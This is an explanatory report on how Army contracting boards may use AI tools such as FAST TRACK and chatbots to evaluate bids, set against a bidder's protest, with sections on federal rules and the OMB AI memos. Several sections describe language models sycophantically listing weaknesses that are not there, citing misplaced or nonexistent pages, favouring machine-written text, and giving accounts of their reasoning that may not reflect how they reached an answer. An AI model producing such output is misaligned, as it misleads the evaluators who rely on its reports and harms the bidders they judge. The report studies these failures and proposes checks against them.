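- The full text of the weakness, side by side with TRAX's proposal. This would reveal whether any citation or quotation was invented, or whether the evaluators had only misplaced the word.
- The other two proposals and the board's findings on them, to test whether the weakness belonged to another bidder.
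- The plan for the evaluation and the instructions and training that the evaluators received, including any permission or ban on using AI.
- Prompts, uploaded files and outputs from any AI tool that board members could use on Army networks.
- A sworn statement from each evaluator about whether they used AI, which tool they used and for what.

Some of these would prove less than they seem to. If an evaluator pasted AI-generated text into a worksheet, the file history would still list the evaluator as the author. A search of the Army's approved tools would miss a commercial chatbot used on a personal phone. A policy allowing or banning AI would not show whether anyone had used it.

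A log showing that an AI tool produced the mirroring sentence would settle the question in TRAX's favor. An early handwritten note with the same mistake would nearly settle it against TRAX, at least for this weakness. Each strength credited to Southwest Range would need the same check, because a board can use AI for only part of a report. The court will decide how much of this evidence TRAX sees.

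## How language models are used to judge bids and where they go wrong

Army contracting staff had access to language models at work before the White Sands bids arrived in July 2025. By that September, in a real competition, one Army team had used an AI tool that drafts a proposal's strengths and weaknesses. These facts make it useful to know how such tools produce findings from a proposal and how a false finding can go unnoticed, though they don't show that the White Sands board used AI.

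### What military buyers have told bidders

The most detailed notice comes from US Special Operations Command, in a solicitation for services such as training, intelligence analysis and program management. The command told bidders that AI might summarize proposals, suggest possible weaknesses and check whether bidders had complied with the solicitation. The tool, according to text quoted by Burr & Forman, is "an output-only system," and its "generated report data is not saved," so if an evaluator rewrites the tool's draft, nobody can later compare the two versions.

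U.S. Special Operations Command (USSOCOM, 2024) first posted the opportunity in August 2024 and issued the final solicitation on March 30, 2026. It planned to collect and evaluate proposals in software called Symphony, though the notice does not identify Symphony as the AI tool. Proposals were due in late May, so any AI-assisted evaluation of them began months after the White Sands award.

The Army has twice added AI to a competition at the last minute. In February 2026, its contracting center at Aberdeen Proving Ground asked companies to propose AI coding tools by March 6. Two days before the deadline, the center added a statement about using AI "to support proposal review and analysis," according to Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026). It canceled the purchase in April.

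Another Army team, behind schedule on a critical program, amended a solicitation days before it closed so that evaluators could use an AI tool called FAST TRACK. The team "knew little about the new system," a member named Barker recalls in the U.S. Army's *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements*. Barker called the result "a huge success" because it put the team back on schedule. Saving time is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether the findings were right.

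### The tools in Army contracting offices

FAST TRACK is the closest known match for the kind of tool TRAX describes. Two officials at the Army's Detroit Arsenal contracting center developed it with headquarters staff, going from concept to prototype in six weeks. They demonstrated it at Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois on July 23, 2025, the month the White Sands bids came in. Urbaniak (2025) explains in *S3COE team adopts FAST TRACK tool for better source selection efficiency* that the tool compares the solicitation with each proposal and lists "strengths, weaknesses, opportunities, and observations." Evaluators can confirm or change each entry and ask the tool to expand on it. The tool then produces a write-up they can use in the evaluation report.

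An Army analyst told Urbaniak that FAST TRACK is "a closed artificial intelligence system, not a language learning module." The analyst probably meant "large language model," but software that discusses findings with its users and writes them up very likely contains one. "Closed" presumably means that proposals stay inside the Army's systems, which protects bidders' trade secrets but doesn't affect accuracy.

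The tool's four categories do not match the ones in the Department of Defense's procedures, which distinguish ordinary from significant weaknesses and have no category for "opportunities." Someone therefore has to judge which of the tool's entries belong in the report and how serious each one is, and an evaluator who accepts the tool's list unchanged skips that step.

Contracting staff also have general-purpose chatbots. *Catalyzing Change* (Groom, 2025) reports that Army Contracting Command held a contest in late 2024 for ideas on using CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, and that more than 1,800 people joined the training sessions. In May 2025 the Army launched another service, the Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, under a five-year, $49 million contract with the company Ask Sage. The service grew out of a project on back-office uses such as summarizing contracting documents, Breaking Defense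 (2025) reported. An evaluator can put a proposal into a chatbot and get a draft description of a weakness without any specialized software.

FAST TRACK was already in use when the White Sands evaluation ended, but the Army was still seeking and testing other AI tools for contracting. Army Contracting Command (2025) told bidders that the Army's August 2025 call for AI to speed up contracting had produced three awards before that autumn's government shutdown. In January 2026, three Army contracting centers began testing prototypes, including one that helps prepare the documents an agency needs before it can ask for bids. Christ (2026), in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, reports that the Army office behind the idea for that prototype expected awards for two source selection tools later in the fiscal year.

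Army officials have openly described what they want from these tools. Jewell (2026), who heads an innovation branch at the Detroit center, lists summarizing large volumes of information, helping to narrow the field and drafting narratives in *AI in Contracting*. Jewell wants AI to produce a document that is 70 to 90 percent finished, which a professional then questions and completes. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) also lists finding compliance gaps and flagging inconsistencies. Lawyers also expect evaluators to use chatbots to merge their separate notes into a consensus report.

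These tasks carry different risks. If a tool reports that a bid lacks a required résumé, an evaluator can check by looking for it. A drafted weakness combines a claim about what the bidder wrote with an opinion about the risk it creates, and the opinion can sound sensible even when the claim is false. If a draft is 90 percent finished, the remaining work may be correcting such a claim.

### Whether the use is increasing

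Defense One introduced its article on the lawsuit by saying that the Department of Defense is "increasingly" using AI in bid evaluations. Washington Technology refers to "several recent solicitations" in which the department disclosed it. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, David Timm, a procurement lawyer at Burr & Forman, counts "only a handful" of such solicitations across the whole government, all from the Department of Defense, so the three notices described above would be a large share of the total.

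A handful of notices does not establish a trend, because nobody has published an earlier number to compare it with. Nobody has counted the boards that use AI without telling bidders either, so more notices could mean that more boards use AI or only that more of them disclose it.

The larger figures in circulation include AI uses other than judging bids. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies' reported AI use more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, but that covers every purpose. Army Contracting Command's contest drew about 85 entries in its first round and 225 in its second, when the Air Force joined. *Game On* (Rawlinson, 2025) describes the Army's top entries, which summarized meetings, drafted routine documents and tracked the closing of old contracts, but did not judge bids. Timm found more than 50 AI uses related to procurement in civilian agencies'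 published lists, including one that helps the Department of Health and Human Services draft technical evaluations. The Department of Defense does not have to publish a comparable list.

It is still fairly clear that the Army is moving toward more AI in contracting. In February 2025 it was asking small companies to build it an AI evaluation tool, and seven months later a team had used FAST TRACK in a competition. The U.S. Army's *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward* reports that senior officials met at the Pentagon for two days in April 2026 to discuss accelerating AI across Army contracting. "Increasingly" is therefore a fair word, but these events don't show what share of Army boards used AI in late 2025, which is the number that matters most for judging TRAX's suspicion.

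### From a long proposal to a short finding

To see how an AI tool can go wrong, suppose that Cedar, the hypothetical bidder for an Army base's vehicle workshops, submits a 200-page proposal. An evaluator asks the tool whether Cedar's plan for taking over the work carries any risk.

The tool first has to give the model the proposal's text. It can load the whole proposal if it fits in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Otherwise it splits the proposal into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, which can separate a paragraph from the heading that explains it or a table from its column titles. Loading everything avoids this, but models have tended to use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near the beginning or end. Timm discussed this "lost in the middle" problem on the podcast AI or Not as a reason to distrust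 AI summaries of proposals.

A tool that splits the proposal must then find the passages relevant to the question. It typically converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. These passages are on the same topic as the question but may not answer it. Cedar's chapter on past performance might admit that the workshops on an earlier contract were short of staff for the first month, then explain how the company fixed the problem. That admission closely matches a question about the risks of taking over. The staffing table for the new contract, which shows a full crew from the first day, contains mostly names and numbers and may match poorly. The model could then receive the admission without the heading that shows it concerns past performance, and not receive the table at all.

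The evaluator also gives the model the solicitation's criteria and some instructions. If the instruction is to list the weaknesses in Cedar's plan, the model will probably list some, whether or not the plan has any. Language models tend to go along with what a request assumes, which researchers call sycophancy. A model may also fault Cedar for leaving out something that staffing plans usually contain but this solicitation didn't request. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that this would mean judging the bid on an unstated criterion, which is one of the more successful grounds for a protest.

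The model now writes in its draft that Cedar's plan would leave the workshops short of staff for the first month, which raises the risk of delayed repairs, and cites page 140 as evidence. Page 140 contains nearly those words, but the finding is false because the page is about a different contract. The finding of a weakness in TRAX's bid seems to have depended on a word from another section, and would fit this pattern if a model wrote it.

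Sometimes the citation is false. Unless the software attaches the page number automatically, the model predicts it as likely text, just as it does the rest of the sentence. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* gives an example from a protester rather than an evaluator. Oready, which GAO sanctioned for repeatedly misusing AI in its protests, cited pages that did not exist in the document. Such errors look worse than Cedar's but are easier to catch, because anyone who looks for the page will find that it isn't there. An evaluator who turns to Cedar's page 140 will find what appears to be confirmation.

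### How often models misreport a document

The most relevant measurements come from outside procurement. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models documents of up to about 20,000 words and asked them to answer requests using only those documents. Three other models judged whether the document supported everything in each answer. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed about 84 percent of the time.

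An answer in that test could run to several paragraphs, and it failed if it contained one unsupported claim, so the error rate for a single short finding could be much lower than 16 percent. But each model received the right document in full, so the test did not include the retrieval mistakes that would have hurt Cedar.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process, including retrieval. They put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a database of real legal documents and cite what they find. Depending on the tool, 17 to 33 percent of answers were hallucinations, meaning that they were wrong or cited a source that did not support them. Legal research is harder than reading a bid in one respect, because the tool has to search a huge collection and may find outdated law. But the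 result shows that a model can misreport real documents even when it is given them and made to cite them.

Both sets of results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The White Sands evaluation took place later, between July 2025, when the bids arrived, and February 2026, when the Army announced the award. The best public models of late 2025 were better than those tested, and those of late 2026 are better still, but an Army evaluator may have had access to an older model. The published rates are evidence that such errors were common enough to plan for, but they don't give an error rate for White Sands.

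### When the model has two bids in front of it

A finding can be accurate and still be unfair. Suppose Cedar and Dover both promise to cross-train their mechanics. If the tool processes the two proposals separately, small differences in wording or chance variation between runs may lead it to list the training as a strength for Dover but leave it out of Cedar's report. An evaluator who checks each of Dover's strengths against Dover's proposal will find them all accurate, and would have to read both bids to notice the unequal treatment.

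Putting both proposals into one request makes comparison easier, but the model may favor one because of the order in which they appear. Models used as graders have also tended to favor longer answers. A page limit reduces this advantage but does not remove it, since one bidder may devote more of its pages to the factor being judged.

Writing style can also affect a model's choices. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more than human raters who saw the same kinds of pairs. The study did not include proposals, and some of the models were already old by 2025. But bidders now use AI to write proposals, so the same preference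 could give a company an advantage because of the software it used.

Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, call this situation the "AI-to-AI procurement paradox." They worry that machines on both sides will shape the outcome before an official forms a view, particularly on matters that are hard to reduce to a checklist, such as innovation and operational risk. So far this is more a prediction than a finding. It would be a serious problem in a competition like White Sands, where matching ratings left the official to compare individual strengths. A tool that described two different approaches in the same stock phrases would hide the differences the official was supposed to weigh.

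### What happens when a person checks the draft

Every military buyer that has disclosed its methods in any detail promises that people make the final judgments. How much that promise means depends on how carefully those people check the tools' output. Roe and Turnipseed warn that officials may defer to a tool's output, especially under time pressure, which is the main reason Army teams give for adopting the tools.

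*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received only sound suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. The first group averaged 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second averaged 73 percent.

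The sample of 44 physicians was small, and diagnosing a patient differs from reading a bid. Errors should be easier to catch in procurement, because an evaluator can check the proposal, while a physician often has to reason from incomplete evidence. But the physicians were experts who knew that AI makes mistakes, and the bad suggestions still lowered their scores, so telling evaluators to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

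Weaknesses are also often much harder to check than strengths. An evaluator can confirm a strength by opening the cited page. But a weakness often rests on a claim that the proposal fails to explain something, so the evaluator has to search the whole proposal for an explanation that may be in another chapter or in different words. A busy evaluator is more likely to skip that search, so a tool's uncorrected mistakes could hurt bidders more often than they help them, even if the tool produces false strengths and false weaknesses at the same rate.

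Group review is supposed to catch what one reader misses because each evaluator first forms a view alone. If they all start from the same AI summary, their views are no longer independent. Four evaluators might each recall that Cedar would be short of staff, but their agreement would add almost no evidence because all four got the claim from the same sentence in the summary.

Using AI to merge the evaluators' notes creates a different risk. One evaluator may have written that the staffing plan "might be thin in the first month, check the table." A model that condenses four sets of notes can reduce this to a statement that the plan is thin in the first month. The board's report then presents the criticism as fact, without showing who had the doubt or whether anyone checked the table.

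### How small error rates add up

According to GAO, the Army made 15 findings on the two companies' mission capability in the White Sands competition, nine for Southwest Range and six for TRAX. The example below uses those 15 findings to show what an error rate means in practice. **The error rates are assumptions**, and the example does not suppose that AI wrote any of the findings.

If each finding has a 2 percent chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 findings are sound is 0.98 to the 15th power, or about 74 percent. That leaves a 26 percent chance of at least one false finding. At an error rate of 5 percent, that chance rises to 54 percent.

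Checking lowers these figures, but by less than one might hope:

| Chance that a draft finding is false | At least one false finding in 15, with no check | If reviewers catch half of the errors | If reviewers catch four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 14% | 6% |
| 5% | 54% | 32% | 14% |

If a tool is right 98 percent of the time and nobody checks its findings effectively, about one evaluation of this size in four would contain a false finding. An office that ran 40 such competitions a year could expect about ten evaluations with at least one false finding. An evaluator might still think the tool dependable, because a check of its first ten findings would most likely turn up no mistakes.

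In practice, the errors would not be independent. If the software garbled a table in one proposal, that could cause several false findings at once, while the evaluation of another proposal had none. This clustering makes an error-free evaluation more likely than the table in this report suggests, but evaluations with errors would tend to have more of them. Many false findings would not change who wins, since a mistake about a minor strength rarely decides an award.

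The arithmetic applies equally to people. An evaluator who misreads a proposal once in every 50 findings produces the same 26 percent.

### The case for using the tools

In its 2025 call for an AI tool, *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation*, the Army described current human evaluations as "heavily error-prone" because of inexperience, mistakes and fatigue. It also said that evaluators treat bidders inconsistently and depart from the published criteria. The Army had reason to stress these problems because it was making the case for a purchase. But GAO's decisions on the Tampa intelligence contract and the three test centers describe errors of the same kind, with no suggestion that a machine was involved.

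Speed is the benefit that officials mention most. The Defense Logistics Agency has published the claim that a tool called Project Fast Track cuts proposal reviews "from weeks to hours." Quality could improve too if evaluators spent the saved time on the hard parts of each bid. Jewell expects this, arguing that less time spent wading through hundreds of pages will allow better evaluations. But that depends on managers leaving the saved time in the schedule. A team that adopts a tool because it is already late will probably use the time to finish sooner.

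Software also has advantages over a tired reader. It can apply the same questions to the last proposal as to the first, and search every page for contradictions. A fair test would therefore compare how the same board judges the same proposals with and without the tool. No military office has published such a comparison. The evidence from Army users so far is mostly praise, including a Rock Island official's remark to Urbaniak that skeptics became "very positive" once they had tried FAST TRACK.

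Evaluators can avoid much of the danger by writing their own findings first and then having a model look for passages that contradict them. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, and a missed mistake leaves the board no worse off, provided that nobody assumes a finding is correct because the model found no contradiction. This search would have had a good chance of flagging the false weakness in TRAX's bid, since the section on realigning employees contained nothing to support it.

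### Checks that catch a false finding

The simplest check is for software, without any AI, to search the proposal for every passage quoted in a draft and reject the draft if the words are missing or on a different page from the one cited. This would eliminate almost all invented quotations and page numbers. It wouldn't check paraphrases, and it would have passed the finding about Cedar because the quoted words were on page 140.

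To catch that mistake, a reader has to look at the chapter heading and ask whether the passage is about the contract on offer. A tool can help by showing the cited passage, with its heading and the surrounding paragraphs, next to the draft finding. When a weakness alleges an omission, the tool should also search again, using several phrasings, for text that would disprove it. In Cedar's case, a search for "first day," "crew" or "staffing table" would probably have turned up the evidence.

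To guard against unequal treatment, an office can give the model identical instructions for every bidder, remove company names where possible, and run the evaluation more than once with the bids in a different order. If the model finds a strength in only some runs, an evaluator should check the proposals and decide whether to credit it. When the model credits a feature in one bid, someone should also look for it in the others.

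Offices can also test the human reviewers. Before a tool goes into use, a trainer could plant false findings in an evaluation of an old proposal and count how many the reviewers catch. That would replace the guesses in the table above with a measured rate. In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, Smalley argues for repeated testing against criteria that the agency sets, and for durable records of what the system did. Smalley works for Seekr, a company that sells AI to the military, and so has an interest in agencies buying systems with these features. The advice is still sound, and a tool that deletes its own output seems to conflict with it.

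The record should include the instructions, the passages the tool retrieved, the model's version, its draft and the evaluator's changes. Some models also produce a written account of their reasoning, but PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* cautions that these accounts do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. The retrieved passages are better evidence because anyone can compare them with the proposal.

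These checks take little time compared with a competition that lasts most of a year. If opening a cited page and reading the section around it takes ten minutes, one person can check 15 findings in two and a half hours. Checking an alleged omission takes longer, perhaps an hour for a long proposal, and a board without time to check it could leave that weakness out of its evaluation.

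## Which rules govern AI in bid evaluation

No federal procurement rule deals specifically with AI in bid evaluation, as Federal News Network reported after TRAX sued. An evaluator who gives a proposal to a language model still has to follow the general rules on judging bids. The evaluator may also have to follow a White House policy on government AI, which does not mention bid evaluation.

### What the procurement rules require of any evaluation

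Under section 15.305 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an evaluation is "an assessment of the proposal" and of the bidder's ability to do the work. The agency must document the relative strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks that support the evaluation. In a tradeoff, it must also record its assessment of each bidder's ability to meet the technical requirements, and a summary or ranking of each technical proposal with a supporting narrative. The section allows any rating method and does not specify who must draft the narrative or whether the drafter must be a person.

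A board could therefore let a tool draft its report without breaking the documentation rule. But if the report cites a weakness based on a plan TRAX never proposed, it doesn't soundly assess TRAX's proposal, whether a person or a tool wrote it. Federal News Network similarly argues that the lack of an AI rule makes a violation harder for a contractor to prove but doesn't protect the agency from legal scrutiny.

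Section 15.303 makes the selecting official responsible for setting up a team with the right contracting, legal, logistics and technical expertise. This implies that the experts will apply their knowledge to the bids. They would apply little, if any, of it if they passed on a tool's findings without reading them.

Timm goes further and argues that the FAR requires "independent and documented judgment from human evaluators," citing section 15.308. But that section requires independent judgment only from the selecting official, and the word "human" does not appear in it. Its drafters presumably had people in mind, but the wording does not rule out software. The Army's assurance that its selecting official did not use AI therefore addresses the section 15.308 requirement. The expectation that each evaluator will first form a view alone comes from the Army's own procedures.

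Agencies must also judge bids only on the published factors, though GAO allows them some discretion. Timm describes a June 2026 decision about the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had paid a 15 percent premium for a bidder that planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The protester objected that the criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found a sufficient "nexus" between the criteria and the tool. By the same reasoning, an agency could properly assign a weakness that a model drafted on a point the solicitation did not spell out, if the weakness had a reasonable link to a published factor.

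### Outside advisers as a model for AI tools

The FAR also restricts the use of support contractors in evaluating proposals. Under the Army's rules, outside advisers have no say over ratings, bidders must be told in advance that advisers will be used, and consent is required before advisers see proprietary material. These are probably the closest existing rules to a policy on AI, because an AI tool also analyzes proposals and produces assessments without being a government official.

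If the Army treated an AI tool like an adviser, the tool could suggest a weakness but not set a rating, and the Army would disclose the tool in the solicitation. Special Operations Command's notice roughly follows this pattern. If the White Sands board used AI, it probably did not follow this pattern, since the Army seems to have given bidders no notice.

The analogy is imperfect because the FAR provision concerns contractor "personnel," which software is not. Consent also protects a bidder from an adviser who might work for a competitor, which is less of a concern with a closed government system. But an adviser can explain under questioning why a plan looked risky, while a language model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable, which is a reason to limit a tool's role more strictly than a person's. Timm notes that no protest about AI evaluation has yet reached a decision on the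 merits, so the analogy is untested.

### The 2026 rewrite of part 15

The older text governed the White Sands competition, which ended five weeks before the Department of Defense switched to the rewritten part 15. The Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2026) published the department's version on March 6, in the fourth batch of class deviations. Under a class deviation, contracting officers follow substitute text while the official regulation stays the same, so the government's FAR website still displayed the old section 15.305 in an edition that took effect on March 13.

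The rewrite of FAR Part 15 moved the rules on evaluating proposals to section 15.202, according to The Nash & Cibinic Report's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk*, a line-by-line comparison, shows that solicitations must still state every factor that will affect the award and its relative importance.

Two of the changes could make a false finding more harmful to bidders in future competitions. Panichelli (2026), in *Decoding a Revolution*, explains that a deficiency is now any part of a bid that does not conform to a "material requirement," which includes anything the solicitation requires at the time of submission. A tool that wrongly reports a missing document could therefore seriously harm a bid. Bidders may also have fewer chances to correct mistakes because, according to the General Services Administration (GSA) summary, a contracting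 officer who holds further negotiations with one bidder no longer has to do so with the others.

### What counts as high-impact AI

The main federal policy on agencies' use of AI is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. In it, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) tells agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI but sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

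A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these interests:

- a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- a person's or entity's access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- a person's or entity's access to critical government resources or services
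- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Elsewhere the memo shortens this list to "rights or safety."

Losing a $450 million contract clearly has a legal and material effect on a company, but it is less clear that the effect is on anything in the list. A bidder could argue that a contract gives it access to "other programs" or to "critical government resources," and the word "entity" helps because it includes companies. But "other programs" comes after education, housing, insurance, credit and employment, which suggests it means things people need access to, such as benefits, rather than work the government buys.

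The memo also lists 15 purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. They include hiring federal employees and deciding on loan applications, but not choosing contractors. The omission is evidence that AI used in bid evaluation isn't high-impact, but it doesn't settle the matter because the list isn't exhaustive.

A bidder at White Sands could also argue from safety, since the presumed purposes include the testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. But the connection is indirect, because an AI tool used by the evaluation board would have helped choose the company that supports the tests, not run them.

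Timm sees "no doubt" that AI bid evaluation is high-impact, because a tool's findings can determine who wins, with significant effects "on contractors and government spending." But the memo's list doesn't include government spending or contractors' interests in general. An agency could therefore reasonably argue from the text that bid evaluation isn't high-impact, though a cautious agency would treat it as if it were.

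### When a draft becomes a principal basis

The memo gives two clues about when AI is a principal basis for a decision. AI can be part of the decision process without being a principal basis, and a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't settle the matter by promising that people make the final choice, because the answer depends on how far those people relied on the AI.

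The word "a" also matters because a decision can have more than one principal basis. In a footnote, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a companion memo known as M-25-22, paraphrases the test as "the primary basis," which would cover fewer uses. But the same footnote adopts the meaning in M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail.

Suppose a tool that checks formatting reports that Cedar, the hypothetical bidder for an Army base's vehicle workshops, has exceeded the page limit. If the contracting officer rejects the bid on the report alone, the report is clearly a principal basis for the decision, even though the task is trivial. If the officer counts the pages before rejecting the bid, the basis is the officer's count. The memo would not cover a simple page-counting program, because its definition of AI excludes software that only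 follows rules written by people.

If every evaluator reads Cedar's full proposal, an AI summary of it is only an aid. But if the evaluators skip the staffing chapter because the summary covers it, all their conclusions about staffing depend on the summary, even if it contains no recommendation and no one decided to rely on it this way. According to the memo, AI creates risks even when decision-makers don't know how much it influenced them.

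Suppose the tool writes that Cedar would be short of staff for the first month, and the board adopts this as a weakness without checking it. The draft is then the principal basis for the weakness, but the decision with a legal effect is the award. The award is based largely on the draft if the selecting official pays more for Dover to avoid a month of idle workshops, but not if the official pays more for Dover's certified mechanics.

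The same tool could therefore be high-impact in one competition but not in another, and the agency wouldn't know which until it had chosen a winner. Since the safeguards include testing before a tool is used, the agency has to classify the tool by its expected role. If the memo covers contract awards at all, a tool that drafts findings should count as high-impact, because some of those findings will decide awards.

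The one weakness assigned to TRAX, among 15 mission capability findings, is unlikely to have been a principal basis for the White Sands award. If an AI tool identified most of Southwest Range's nine strengths, its output would be much more likely to qualify. TRAX's complaint that the record doesn't show who identified those strengths therefore matters more here than its claim of a hallucination.

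### What the safeguards involve

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data and model, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

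Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor its performance, train and assess the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. Vought also requires agencies, where appropriate, to let users and the public comment, and to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can use existing appeal procedures, so bid protests might satisfy that last requirement. But bidders who don't know that a tool drafted a finding can't raise that fact in an appeal.

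The memo doesn't set an acceptable error rate. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the memo doesn't refer to the government's AI Risk Management Framework either. An agency could learn that one in 20 of a tool's draft findings is false and still accept the risk. Bidders would benefit mainly from the paperwork: test results, a reviewer's concerns and the name of the official who approved the tool.

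Agencies can also avoid some of these requirements. The chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Limited pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. An early trial of FAST TRACK, the Army's tool for drafting strengths and weaknesses, might have qualified. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that the pilot exemption was new in this memo, which also dropped a Biden-era requirement to notify the public about such systems in plain language.

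The timing also weakens any argument that the Army broke these rules at White Sands. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the safeguards in place, and the Army announced its award almost two months earlier. The memo separately requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys any high-impact use of AI, so the Army may already have had to comply with that part in 2025. But missing paperwork from that period would be weak evidence of a violation.

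### Whether the memo binds the Department of Defense

Timm writes that both OMB memos exempt the Department of Defense, and quotes the words "except for the Department of Defense" as proof. In M-25-21, those words appear in the provision on publishing inventories of AI uses, not in the scope clause. The scope clause covers all agencies that meet a statutory definition, "except as specifically noted." The definition, quoted in a footnote, includes every "executive department," such as the Department of Defense, and every "military department," such as the Army.

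The memo also excuses the Department of Defense from listing its most important current and planned AI uses in its AI strategy. But the table of required actions at the end applies the high-impact safeguards to every agency outside the intelligence community. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) describes "certain exclusions" for the department, not a complete exemption. The companion memo on buying AI also has no general exemption for the department. Timm's reading is therefore wrong under the official text, and the Army must follow the safeguards for high-impact AI.

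M-25-21 excludes AI that is part of a national security system. The statutory definition covers systems for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, and generally leaves out routine business software for tasks like payroll and logistics. A tool for judging bids on a support contract looks like routine business software. The exclusion could apply, however, if the purchase were classified or the tool ran inside a protected military system.

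Because the Army does not have to publish an inventory, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it applies the safeguards. Agencies must publish a summary when they decide that a use on the list of purposes presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, but bid evaluation is not on that list. The Army could therefore decide that FAST TRACK is not high-impact without publishing anything. For a bidder, this is similar to the exemption that Timm describes. The memo also states that it creates no rights for the public, so even a proven breach would not automatically help TRAX in court.

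For national security systems, Vought refers agencies to the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which builds on principles the department adopted in 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability would favor recording which findings an AI tool drafted, but the principles are too general to establish which records an evaluation board should keep. The department's better-known directive on autonomy covers weapons.

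An Army policy on generative AI might be more useful, because it could state whether evaluators may put a bidder's proposal into a chatbot and what they must check afterward. M-25-21 required agencies to develop such policies within 270 days, by the end of December 2025, a deadline that fell before the Army announced a winner at White Sands.

### How civilian agencies classify their tools

Civilian agencies do have to publish inventories, and Timm found that they rarely treat procurement tools as high-impact. Of the more than 50 procurement-related uses he counted in the 2026 inventories, agencies gave that label to only one, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) system for adjudicating claims and making financial decisions. The unlabeled uses include the Department of Energy's "AI for Vendor Compliance" and the Department of Health and Human Services tool that helps draft technical evaluations.

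The drafting tool best supports Timm's argument because it does roughly what TRAX suspects a tool did at White Sands. But his count of 50 uses includes administrative functions as well as evaluation, and many of those uses may have little effect on who wins a contract. The count also doesn't show how many of the 50 uses are wrongly classified.

The high-impact label affects what agencies must do and what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets civilian agencies report certain kinds of use by certifying on a form that they exist, but requires a separate entry for each high-impact use. According to Timm, VA advertised "automated compliance checks" and automated drafting of procurement documents without calling them high-impact. It had no independent review, ongoing monitoring or operator training for these tools.

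In June 2026, VA's inspector general criticized the department for not classifying its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact. VA's leaders had compared using a chatbot to using a search engine, an analogy the inspector general called "flawed." The report was about clinical use, though Timm presents it as part of the same problem. M-25-21 expressly presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for diagnosing or treating patients, but it has no such presumption for procurement. The criticism of the analogy applies to procurement too, because a chatbot writes new statements about a document, while a traditional search engine mainly helps the reader find it.

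A month earlier, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general had found inadequate controls on approved AI uses and warned that poor inventories increased the risk of "shadow AI," or tools staff use without approval. An agency that does not know which tools its staff use cannot assure bidders that no one used AI. Timm adds that the Department of Health and Human Services came under a similar audit in July.

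Agencies have complied poorly with AI rules before. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under major federal AI policies. Nearly half of the agencies had not published a required inventory, even though they were demonstrably using machine learning.

### Proposals to tell bidders and keep records

Timm argues that the OMB memos already require civilian agencies to tell bidders about high-impact AI in the solicitation. In M-25-22, Vought tells agencies to disclose planned high-impact uses in solicitations "when practicable," but that memo is about buying AI. If the Army bought a high-impact evaluation tool, it would have to tell the companies competing to sell the tool, though the memo does not clearly require it to tell the companies whose bids it would later evaluate with the tool.

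M-25-22 applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, and the White Sands solicitation came out four months earlier. A clear duty to tell bidders about the use of AI in bid evaluation would require a new rule.

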